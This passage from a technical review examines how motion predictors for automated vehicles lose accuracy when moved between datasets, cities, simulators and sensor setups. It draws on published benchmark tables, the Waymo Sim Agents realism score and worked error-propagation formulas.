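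Their comparison of predictors also shows why reports should give errors in metres. After the move from Waymo to Argoverse 2, QCNet and EP-Q had almost the same minFDE with six paths, at 1.21 and 1.20 metres, although QCNet's had risen by 74% and EP-Q's by only 49%. EP-Q's percentage was lower mainly because it started from a higher error, so the percentages alone make it look far more robust than it was. QCNet was also at a disadvantage because limited memory forced the researchers to include only the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements when training it on Waymo.

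### Three datasets and three cities

Feng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of driving datasets available in 2024. Their main score, Brier-minFDE, adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave its best path. These are the results for MTR:

| Training data | Training examples | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
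| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each column gives the loss on one target dataset. On Argoverse 2, the MTR trained on Waymo was 75% worse than the one trained on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, it was only 8% worse than the one trained on nuScenes. However, the nuScenes predictor had so few training examples that it is a weak standard of comparison, and training on all three datasets lowered the error to 2.27. The small gap therefore does not show that the move to nuScenes is easy.

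Joint training helped most with rare manoeuvres. On nuScenes, the error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but rose slightly for stationary cars. However, the joint training set includes data from every target, so these results show the value of adding target data and provide little evidence about accuracy in a place with no recordings.

Waymo's dataset transferred best of the three. To test whether this was due to its size, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot, a small predictor with 1.5 million parameters, on 30,000 examples from each dataset. Waymo's still transferred best. They attribute this to variety, since its share of turns is about twice that of the other two and it has fewer vehicles whose motion is easy to extrapolate. Size probably matters too. On Argoverse 2, the AutoBot trained on Waymo scored 1.14 worse than the one trained on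 Argoverse 2 when each had 30,000 examples, and 0.72 worse when both used their full datasets.

They then compared cities within nuPlan, using 10,000 examples from each. This keeps the dataset's format and processing the same, so the differences come closer to the effect of place alone:

| Training city | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
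| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The predictor trained in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, had twice the local predictor's error in Pittsburgh. The predictor trained in Boston also did badly in Pittsburgh, with an error of 4.1 against the local predictor's 2.4, so driving on the other side of the road explains only part of the loss. AutoBot might lose less accuracy if it were trained on more than 10,000 examples per city.

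Later work has not closed the gap between datasets. *RetroMotion* (2025) repeated the transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2 with a newer predictor. Its Brier-minFDE was 3.51, within the range of 3.23 to 3.63 for the three predictors that Feng and colleagues tested. Its miss rate was lower, at 31% compared with their 40% to 45%, but its Brier-minFDE was still far above the 2.08 of an MTR trained on Argoverse 2.

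Accuracy on the original dataset is also a poor guide to which predictor will transfer best. *STEP* (2025) transferred predictors from Argoverse 2 to rounD, a drone-recorded dataset of German roundabouts. FJMP and Wayformer had performed about equally well on Argoverse 2, but FJMP did much worse on rounD. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that errors fell by up to 44% when scenes filmed from the air were added to the nuScenes training set.

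Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to forecast from the data how much accuracy would be lost. They converted 24 datasets to 10 recordings a second, compared predictions 3 seconds ahead, and tested all 552 ordered pairs of different datasets. They also trained one network on all the datasets together to summarise each road user's behaviour as 32 numbers. For each dataset, they fitted a Gaussian distribution using the mean and covariance of these numbers, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of these distributions.

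This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It is asymmetric, so it can represent a move that is harder in one direction than in the other. Westny and colleagues found that transfer tended to be better when the divergence was smaller, both zero-shot and after further training on the target. A company with some target recordings could use such a measure to choose among source datasets. But five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, and several others only motorway traffic. Part of the correlation may come from distinguishing these kinds of data, which is much easier than ranking similar cities.

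### Splitting one dataset in different ways

Comparing datasets always changes several factors at once. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, instead split about 45,000 Waymo scenes in four different ways. For each split, they trained on 70% of the scenes, validated on another 15% of the same kind (the "seen" scenes) and tested on the remaining 15%.

One split was random, as a control. Another held out the scenes with the most background road users and deleted these road users from the test scenes. Background road users were those that human annotators had not marked as influencing the recording vehicle. A third split held out the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. The last grouped scenes by the shape of their road network and held out the most distinct groups, which consisted mainly of scenes with long, straight roads.

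Navarro and colleagues trained four established predictors and a simple baseline that sees only the past track of the vehicle it predicts. They counted a collision when a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. The table shows how errors changed from the seen to the held-out scenes:

| Held-out scenes | minFDE, mean of all five | minFDE, baseline | Collision rate, mean of all five |
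|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Many background road users, deleted | +21% | +12% | −22% |
| High safety relevance | +11% | +3% | +26% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13% | −5% | −5% |

The baseline does not use data about other road users, so deleting them cannot affect it, yet its error rose by 12% on the crowded scenes. Part of the 21% must therefore come from the vehicles in those scenes moving less predictably. On the distinct road layouts, the baseline's error fell, partly because straight roads are easier to predict. The other four predictors got worse there by 17% on average, and would probably have got even worse if the scenes had been equally difficult.

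Navarro and colleagues combine the errors into two scores. Both start from a ratio, the error of a reference divided by the error of the predictor, so a value above 1 means that the predictor is better. For each kind of error, the score is the geometric mean of the ratios on seen and held-out scenes:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{reference}_{\text{seen}}}{\text{predictor}_{\text{seen}}} \times \frac{\text{reference}_{\text{held out}}}{\text{predictor}_{\text{held out}}}}$$

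For "quality" the reference is the simple baseline. On the road-layout split, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.717 metres on seen scenes and 2.934 on held-out ones, and the baseline had 8.042 and 7.676:

$$\text{quality} = \sqrt{\frac{8.042}{2.717} \times \frac{7.676}{2.934}} = \sqrt{2.960 \times 2.616} \approx 2.78$$

For "stability" the reference is the same type of predictor trained and tested on the random split, where Wayformer had 2.306 and 2.327:

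$$\text{stability} = \sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.717} \times \frac{2.327}{2.934}} = \sqrt{0.849 \times 0.793} \approx 0.82$$

Averaging over five kinds of error and the three shifted splits gives the overall scores:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

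The two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other because stability measures the increase in each predictor's error relative to its own original error. The same increase therefore counts for less if the predictor was inaccurate to begin with. On the crowded scenes, the baseline's minFDE rose by 1.39 metres, from 11.36 to 12.76, and Wayformer's by only 0.52, from 2.43 to 2.94. These are increases of 12% and 21%, so Wayformer counts as less stable even though its error grew by fewer metres and was still about a quarter of the baseline's. A strong predictor also gets much of its accuracy from the map and other road users, and some of what it learned about them may no longer apply after a shift.

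AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45% on the safety split, the largest increase of the five predictors, but at 3.2% it was still the lowest. An engineer choosing a predictor should therefore look at the error on the held-out scenes before the size of the increase.

Stability scores may also partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per split and attributed all the differences to the shift. But the baseline's minFDE was about 10.6 metres on the random split and 8.0 and 7.7 metres on the two parts of the road-layout split. All the splits divide the same collection of scenes, so a different mix of scenes can hardly explain the lower error on both parts. The training runs probably differed. Repeating each run several times would show how much of a stability score is due to chance.

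### When displacement error hides the danger

The safety split builds on *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), which scored Waymo scenes by features such as speed, hard braking and time to collision. It also computed what would have happened if each road user had continued along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. If a driver brakes early for a cyclist, for example, the recording looks harmless, but the hypothetical version contains a near miss. Stoler and colleagues held out the highest-scoring 20% of scenes and trained on the rest.

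Measuring only displacement error can miss harm caused by a shift. MTR's average displacement error rose only from 0.72 metres on ordinary scenes to 0.74 on the held-out ones, and its final displacement error stayed at 1.59 metres. But its collision rate, the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the other road users' recorded paths, rose from 0.044 to 0.100.

Part of the increase comes from the scenes themselves, because even the recorded tracks "collided" more often in the held-out scenes (0.017) than in ordinary ones (0.005). This is perhaps because road users pass closer together there and the recorded positions are slightly inaccurate. Subtracting these rates from MTR's leaves 0.083 for the held-out scenes, still about double the 0.039 for ordinary ones. When Stoler and colleagues held out unusual road shapes instead, the collision rate fell by 15%.

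Giving safety-relevant road users more weight in training and penalising predicted paths that led to collisions lowered MTR's collision rate on the held-out scenes to 0.086 but raised its average error from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. Neither score shows which of the two predictors is safer, because that depends on how the planner uses the predicted paths.

### A dataset designed around shift

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) provides a dataset already split into standard and shifted scenes. One fleet recorded every scene using the same perception software, and each scene has 5 seconds of past motion and 5 seconds to predict. The standard training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain, sleet or snow. Two further sets of about 27,000 scenes each come from the same conditions. The shifted development set has 9,569 scenes from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin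 in Israel, and the shifted evaluation set has 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in Michigan. The shifted sets include wet and snowy weather.

An engineer can thus tune a method on some new places and test it on others, which is closer to a real launch than tuning and testing on the same places. On the evaluation data, Malinin and colleagues' five-network ensemble had a minADE of 0.777 metres in dry Moscow and 1.014 metres in the shifted places, an increase of 31%. On the development data the increase was 16%, so results from one set of new cities may not carry over to another.

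In the standard split, place and weather change together, so the 31% cannot be attributed to either alone. That figure is also measured relative to performance at home, with no predictor trained on the target for comparison. The dataset makes it possible to fix both problems. Every scene is labelled for place and precipitation, so one can test on the dry scenes alone. The standard split also leaves out 19,349 training scenes from Ann Arbor, enough to train at least a modest local predictor.

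The split has two versions, and published results may use either, so comparing them requires checking which one was used. The competition page, Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, puts Tel Aviv in the development set and Innopolis in the evaluation set, the reverse of the paper's arrangement. The competition also scored whether a predictor's uncertainty was highest where its errors were largest, which matters for detecting shift while driving.

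### More places or more data

A company with a limited budget can record more hours in one city or fewer hours in each of several. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared these options using a world model, a network that learns how scenes develop over time. The network converts the first 30 moments of a scene into an internal summary and predicts the summary of the next 20. Its "surprise score" is the mean squared difference between the predicted summary and the summary it computes from what actually happened. The score does not measure a predicted path's error in metres.

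Jaiswal trained the network on different sets of scenes and tested it on Argoverse 2:

| Training data | Scenes | Surprise on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 |

With the number of scenes held at 63,000, the mixture lowered surprise by 16.5%. But the mixture was a random sample from a pool of 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so about three quarters of it came from Argoverse 2, the dataset used for testing. The test was therefore not zero-shot for the mixture, and the improvement may come more from training on Argoverse 2 scenes than from diversity.

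The result for 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes would be better evidence, because the mixture outperformed a larger amount of purely local data. However, it comes from a single run in which training became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution about it. Each network's surprise score is also calculated from its own internal summaries, so a network whose summaries vary less could get a lower score without modelling traffic any better.

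Feng and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized samples is more relevant to motion prediction because it measured displacement. They found that 30,000 Waymo examples transferred better than 30,000 from either of the other datasets, which supports the view that variety matters but does not show that the variety has to be geographic. Waymo's advantage could equally come from its larger share of turns, and a company could also find more turns by searching its recordings from one city.

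### Place, sensors, labels and selection

An accuracy gap between two datasets combines the effects of at least four differences. The places differ in their roads, traffic rules and driving habits. The sensors differ in range and in what they can detect around other vehicles. The labelling software can also differ. The tracks in Shifts, unlike Waymo's, come from software running on the vehicle. Datasets also differ in whether their data were selected. Demmler and colleagues list Shifts and their own Bosch dataset as unselected, unlike Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2.

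A common format removes few of these differences. Demmler and colleagues copied the structure of Argoverse 2 exactly, but their recordings from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale include country roads and motorways, with speeds up to about 150 km/h, compared with about 70 km/h in Argoverse 2. The two datasets' maps also divide lanes into segments differently. If a predictor loses accuracy when moved from one dataset to the other, the cause could be German driving, faster roads or differences in how the maps were drawn.

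A company can separate these causes better than a researcher with public data, because it controls its own recordings:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The city | Vehicle, software and selection rules |
| Sensors | The vehicle's sensors | Streets, time of day and software |
| Labelling | The software that produces the tracks | The raw recordings |
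| Scene selection | The rule for choosing scenes | The full set of drives and their labels |

The Bosch recordings from Sunnyvale contain more motorway driving than those from Stuttgart, so comparing the two cities as a whole would partly compare motorways with town streets. Matching the scenes by road type and speed first would give a better estimate of how much accuracy a predictor loses when it is moved from one city to the other.

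## Moving between simulation and the road

A simulator lets engineers test a predictor on far more scenes than a test fleet could record, including scenes too dangerous to stage on a street. Most simulators in prediction research do not simulate cameras or lidar. They move boxes around a map and pass the boxes' tracks directly to the predictor. Moving a predictor between such a simulator and the road changes at least four things.

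### Four differences between a simulator and the road

Take again the vehicle waiting to turn left across an oncoming car:

| Difference | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of other road users | Simulated drivers always brake for a turning vehicle, and real drivers only sometimes do | Conditional |
| State estimates | The simulator supplies the car's exact speed, and a real tracker only an estimate | Covariate and conditional |
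| Map | The simulated map omits a crosswalk where real drivers slow down | Conditional if the predictor has no input for crosswalks, covariate if it has one but never saw it used |
| Reactions to the automated vehicle | A replayed car keeps its recorded speed when the vehicle pulls out | Conditional at first, then also covariate as the scene departs from the recording |

Noise causes both kinds of shift. Let $z$ be the car's true state and $x$ the tracker's estimate. In the simulator, $x = z$. On the road, if the noise itself says nothing about the future,

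$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

A car whose speed is estimated at 11 metres per second may be travelling at 10 or 12, which makes a difference of 6 metres in its position after 3 seconds. The same input can therefore lead to a wider range of futures on the road than in simulation, even if real drivers behave exactly like simulated ones. A predictor trained on exact speeds will tend to be overconfident. Public benchmarks do little to reveal this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, in most of them the inputs are also assumed to be noise-free.

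### Replayed, scripted and learned traffic

The size of the differences in behaviour and reactions depends on what controls the simulated traffic. The simplest method replays a recording, so nobody reacts to the automated vehicle. If the automated vehicle brakes earlier than the test vehicle did in the recording, a replayed car may drive into it from behind. Montali, Lambert and colleagues note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) that replay makes other drivers seem much more aggressive than they are. Replay works best when the automated vehicle stays close to the test vehicle's recorded path.

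Scripted traffic follows fixed rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its preferred speed, the gap to the car ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. These cars react to other traffic, but Montali and colleagues call them overly accommodating. A planner may look safe among them because they brake whenever the car it controls pulls out in front of them.

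Learned traffic comes from a network trained on recordings. SMART, the basis of several leading systems, works much like a language model. It repeatedly selects each road user's next half-second of motion from a fixed vocabulary. Each selection depends on the updated scene, so simulated drivers can respond to the automated vehicle. However, small errors can compound, as in any system that learns to drive by imitation.

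A learned simulator is a motion predictor running in a loop. All the entries in Waymo's 2023 challenge built on existing prediction methods, most of them on MTR. This is a problem for anyone using such a simulator to test a predictor, because both may have learned from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no mopeds weaving between cars, the simulator will not produce any, and the predictor will not be tested on them.

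### How Waymo's challenge computes realism

The most widely used measure of simulated traffic is the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded history and produce 32 versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. The score uses those 32 versions to estimate how probable the recorded future is.

For speed, the calculation takes all the simulated speeds of one road user, 80 moments in each of 32 versions, and sorts them into a histogram. It then finds the bin $b_t$ that contains the recorded speed at each moment $t$, and the share $p(b_t)$ of simulated speeds in that bin. The likelihood for speed is the geometric mean of these shares:

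$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(b_t)\right)$$

If the recorded car spends half its time in a bin that holds 40% of the simulated speeds, and half in a bin that holds 20%, then $m = \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.28$. If all 32 versions copied the recording exactly, each bin would hold 50% and $m$ would be 0.5 rather than 1, because the histogram ignores when each speed occurred. Montali and colleagues left out timing deliberately, so that a simulated driver need not brake at the same moment as the real one.

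For collisions, the calculation instead records only whether a road user collides at any point in each version. If the real car did not collide and the simulated one does in 4 of the 32 versions, the likelihood is about 28/32, or 0.88.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten such measures in the 2025 rules. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, and the same two for turning). Three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision), and three the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge, and running red lights). The published scores fit weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map. SMART-R1, for example, a version of SMART that *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced, scores

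$$0.20 \times 0.4940 + 0.45 \times 0.8109 + 0.35 \times 0.9194 = 0.7855$$

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list these scores under the 2025 rules:

| Traffic | Motion | Interaction | Map | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
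| Recorded human driving | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) report a slightly higher score, 0.7867, for their own version of SMART. But they assume in their comparison that no system loses points for red lights. Under that assumption TrajTok's score also rises, to 0.7861, so the leading systems are practically level.

In 2023, under the older rules, constant velocity scored 0.287, the best entry 0.645 and recorded driving 0.722. The best entry had closed 82% of the gap between constant velocity and recorded driving, and SMART-R1 has closed 89%, though the comparison is rough because the measures and weights have changed. Scripted traffic is further behind, and *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives the rule-based simulator SUMO a score of 0.653 under the 2024 rules.

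The usable part of the scale is narrower than 0 to 1. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* recomputes the score in an open-source simulator, on 229 scenes without labelling errors. Vehicles taking random actions scored 0.485, and recorded driving scored 0.832. A difference of 0.03 between two simulators is therefore about 9% of the range between random and recorded driving.

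### What a high realism score leaves untested

Someone testing a predictor needs to know how simulated traffic will respond to their own vehicle, which the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge does not measure. Entrants simulate the automated vehicle themselves, and the scoring compares it with the recorded one. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that it would be valuable to test against a driving policy the entrant does not control. Simulated drivers could score well around a vehicle that drives like Waymo's and still respond unrealistically to a more hesitant one.

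The challenge also leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Each simulation lasts only 8 seconds. The starting tracks were produced with offline software and come only from Waymo's own recordings, so the challenge does not test performance on noisy tracks or in other countries. The scoring covers selected road users, mostly those with long, complete tracks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds measures of how often all road users collide, leave the road and run red lights.

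In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested how the collision measure affects the overall score. Collisions and leaving the road each make up 25% of the score. Adding one collision to each of 32 copies of a recording lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single copy hardly changed it, because the measure does not count repeated collisions within one copy.

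Labelling errors distort the score too. In 5,000 Waymo scenes, 4.2% of the recorded tracks appeared to collide with something and 16.3% appeared to leave the road, which Cornelisse attributes mainly to mistakes in the labels. Simulated drivers that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

A higher realism score may therefore not mean better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a small version of SMART scored 0.755 and a system trained mostly by trial and error scored 0.725, although SMART collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys. Small improvements in the score also become weaker evidence of realism once developers train on it, as Ahmadi and colleagues did with their system. They suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because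 of flaws in the measure.

### Does lower prediction error lead to better driving?

Researchers can also use simulators to check whether the predictor with the lowest error on recordings produces the best driving. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran an early experiment on this in SUMMIT, a simulator with real-world maps and dense, reactive traffic. They recorded 59,944 scenarios in the simulator, trained predictors on 80% of them and measured the error on the rest. Then they had a simulated vehicle drive 50 scenarios with each of eight predictors, and measured the error again during these drives. They calculated driving performance as the average of normalised scores for keeping at least a metre from others, speed and smoothness.

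They used two planners. RVO is a simple one that looks a short way ahead and treats predictions as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' responses. If accuracy determined driving performance, the correlation between error and performance would be −1. The published figures imply these correlations:

| Prediction error measured | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| On recorded scenarios | 0.00 | +0.65 |
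| While driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Lower error on recordings did not go with better driving, and with DESPOT it went with worse driving. Tran and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to what they call the "dynamics gap", the feedback between the vehicle's driving and the traffic around it, which recordings leave out. They calculate that it accounts for 77.0% of the discrepancy with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT.

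With RVO, scoring the best of several paths on the recordings instead of a single path closed 70% of the discrepancy without any driving. This 70% and the 77% add up to more than 100%, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. With only eight predictors, the correlation of −0.51 could also be due to chance. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because a vehicle that drives badly may create scenes that are harder to predict.

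Computing time also affected the result. In the experiment above, the simulator waited for each prediction. Tran and colleagues then limited the time available to DESPOT:

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Performance in real time | With 10 times as long | With 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
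| LSTM (a small neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the crudest method did best because it left the planner the most time to search. Faster hardware would reduce this advantage, so the ranking may not apply to a current vehicle. Training and testing also took place in the same simulator.

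Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested the same claim with predictors trained on real traffic from nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts. They measured the predictors' errors on nuPlan recordings, then ran the predictors with two planners in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each, with replayed traffic. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user. The other kept separate plans ready for different predicted paths.

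| Predictor | minADE, nuPlan recordings | minADE, while driving | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, multi-path planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.57 m | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.64 m | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.69 m | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.85–3.00 m | 1.52–2.93 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |
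| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |

MTR-Mini had the best driving score of the learned predictors, although Wayformer predicted more accurately. MTR-Mini's lead over Wayformer was only 0.013, which a single collision could account for. A collision that is the vehicle's fault reduces a scene's score to zero, so it can lower the average over 50 scenes by up to 0.02. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim, that beyond a certain accuracy, further gains make little difference to driving. Below that level accuracy still matters, because simple motion rules did clearly worse than the learned predictors with the multi-path planner.

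The planner mattered more than the choice among good predictors. With the single-path planner, the vehicle collided in 12% of scenes even with perfect predictions. AutoBot did particularly badly with this planner, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this was because its predictions jumped from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance, so the effect may depend on the planner.

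The learned predictors' errors rose by about half once the vehicle was driving. The 50 scenes were harder than average, and the vehicle was often in places where the recorded vehicle had never been. Measuring the errors on the original recordings of the same 50 scenes would show how much of the rise came from each cause. The traffic was replayed and could not react to the vehicle, so the experiment did not test the feedback that Tran and colleagues considered most important.

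### Training predictors on synthetic scenes

Engineers can also train predictors on simulated data. In *On the Way to Reliable Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic*, Rock, Bleher and colleagues (2024) trained a small BMW predictor on simulated junctions, on drone recordings of German junctions, or on an equal mixture of the two. The three training sets were similar in size, and the recorded one had 900,000 examples. They tested the predictors on a real junction and a simulated one, both absent from the training data, and on a simulated obstacle in the road with oncoming traffic.

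On the real junction, predictors trained only on simulated data had much larger errors than the others. Rock and colleagues point out that the simulated drivers followed fixed rules and rarely responded to one another. The simulated data also contained no pedestrians or cyclists. On the simulated junction, predictors trained on simulated data did better than those trained on recordings, but those trained on a mixture of the two did best.

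Mixing simulated and recorded scenes in training gave only a small overall gain. Rock and colleagues scored the plausibility of the predictions, including whether they stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The best predictor trained on the mixture scored 73%, compared with 72% for recordings alone and 66% for simulation alone. Two of the three scenes behind these averages were simulated, which favours training sets that include simulated data. The predictor also received no past motion, so a modern one might benefit more or less from mixing. The study's main practical result is that simulated scenes could replace half of the recorded ones without an obvious loss.

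More recent work relies much more on generated traffic. In self-play, copies of one network control all the vehicles and learn by trial and error. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving software this way in generated traffic on real maps, but evaluated it only in simulators. Other researchers generate traffic for testing. Lu and colleagues built simulated drivers with adjustable speed, acceleration and caution. An early version seemed to respond very strongly to the speed setting, but only because 76% of the road users had stalled. In the final version, road users kept 95% of their real speed.

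The studies run in different directions:

| Study | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Simulated traffic | Same simulator |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Real recordings | Simulator with replayed traffic |
| Ullrich and colleagues | Real recordings, then simulated traffic | Simulator (CarMaker) |
| Wu and colleagues | Generated traffic on real maps | Simulators |
| Rock and colleagues | Simulated, real or mixed | Real recordings and simulated scenes |

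Only Rock and colleagues tested a simulation-trained predictor on real traffic, and they used recordings, not a vehicle on the road. Success in moving from real data to a simulator does not show that the reverse would work. Real traffic includes drivers who give way and drivers who do not, so training data from it probably includes behaviour similar to that of a simulated driver scripted always to give way. A predictor trained only on that scripted driver has no examples of drivers who refuse to give way.

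### Checks before trusting a simulated result

1. Start the simulator from recorded scenes in the target city and let it run. Compare the simulated traffic with the recordings for speeds, gaps, collisions and red-light violations, and include every road user. A realism score from Waymo's data cannot replace this comparison.
2. Measure the predictor's minADE and miss rate on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. If it does much better on the simulated ones, the simulated traffic is too easy to predict.
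3. Repeat the test with other kinds of traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) ran five planners against four kinds, including scripted and learned drivers. If the better of two predictors changes with the traffic, the simulator has not settled which one to use.
4. Give the predictor tracks with the errors of the real tracker and the map that the vehicle will carry, and run everything at the speed of the vehicle's own computer.
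5. Count the independent runs. After $n$ runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 50 runs that is 6%.
6. Use the simulator to forecast something that the company can check on the road with a safety driver, such as which of two predictors will cause more hard braking. A simulator that gets several such forecasts right deserves more trust, at least for similar streets and similar changes to the software.

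## Moving to a vehicle with different sensors and software

Changing the vehicle can cause a distribution shift even if the predictor, streets and traffic rules stay the same, because the quality of the tracks depends on the sensors, their placement and the perception software.

### How a new vehicle changes the tracks

| Change to the vehicle | Likely effect on the tracks |
|---|---|
| Cameras instead of lidar | Larger position errors |
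| Sensors mounted lower | Parked cars hide more road users, so tracks start later and break more often |
| Shorter range | Distant road users are missing or have a short history |
| Lower frame rate | Fewer positions per second, and more mistakes in linking them |
| New tracking software | Different delay, smoothing and rules for starting or ending a track |

A mistake in linking can cause an identity switch, in which the tracker attaches one road user's position to another's track. If it confuses two cyclists who pass close together, the predictor receives tracks in which both seem to swerve. A missed road user gets no forecast, and a false detection may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

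New software can also add delay. If it takes 0.2 seconds longer to process each frame, an oncoming car at 11 metres per second travels another 2.2 metres in that time. The software can correct for a known delay if the car holds its speed, but not if the driver has just braked.

A sensor's viewpoint can make a stationary object appear to move. Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a parked van from behind. Its lidar reaches only the rear doors, so the detector has to estimate the van's length, and its estimate is 1 metre too short. When the vehicle draws level, the lidar reaches the side of the van, the estimated box grows by a metre, and its centre moves forward by half a metre. If this takes one second, the parked van appears to move at 0.5 metres per second. A vehicle with sensors in other places would make this error at other moments.

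Noise also changes what a track implies about the future, as it does in the move from a simulator to the road. A small sideways movement in a precise track may be the start of a lane change, but in a noisy track it is usually measurement error. A predictor trained on precise tracks could therefore forecast many lane changes that never happen.

### How position noise grows into prediction error

A simple calculation shows how errors of a few centimetres become errors of metres. Suppose a predictor fits a straight line to a car's last $n$ positions along the road and extends it into the future. Each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $t_i$ are the times of the positions and $\bar{t}$ is their mean, the standard error of the estimated speed is

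$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

With 11 positions at 10 Hz, the track covers one second and the sum is 1.1. Noise of 0.10 metres therefore gives a speed error of $0.10/\sqrt{1.1} \approx 0.095$ metres per second. The standard error of the position $h$ seconds after the last measurement, at time $t_n$, is

$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_n + h - \bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

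For 5 seconds ahead, this comes to about 0.5 metres. The same formulas show what happens with other tracks:

| Positions | Frame rate | Noise | Speed error | Position error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 Hz | 0.10 m | 0.095 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 11 | 10 Hz | 0.20 m | 0.19 m/s | 1.1 m |
| 6 | 5 Hz | 0.10 m | 0.12 m/s | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 10 Hz | 0.10 m | 0.7 m/s | 3.6 m |

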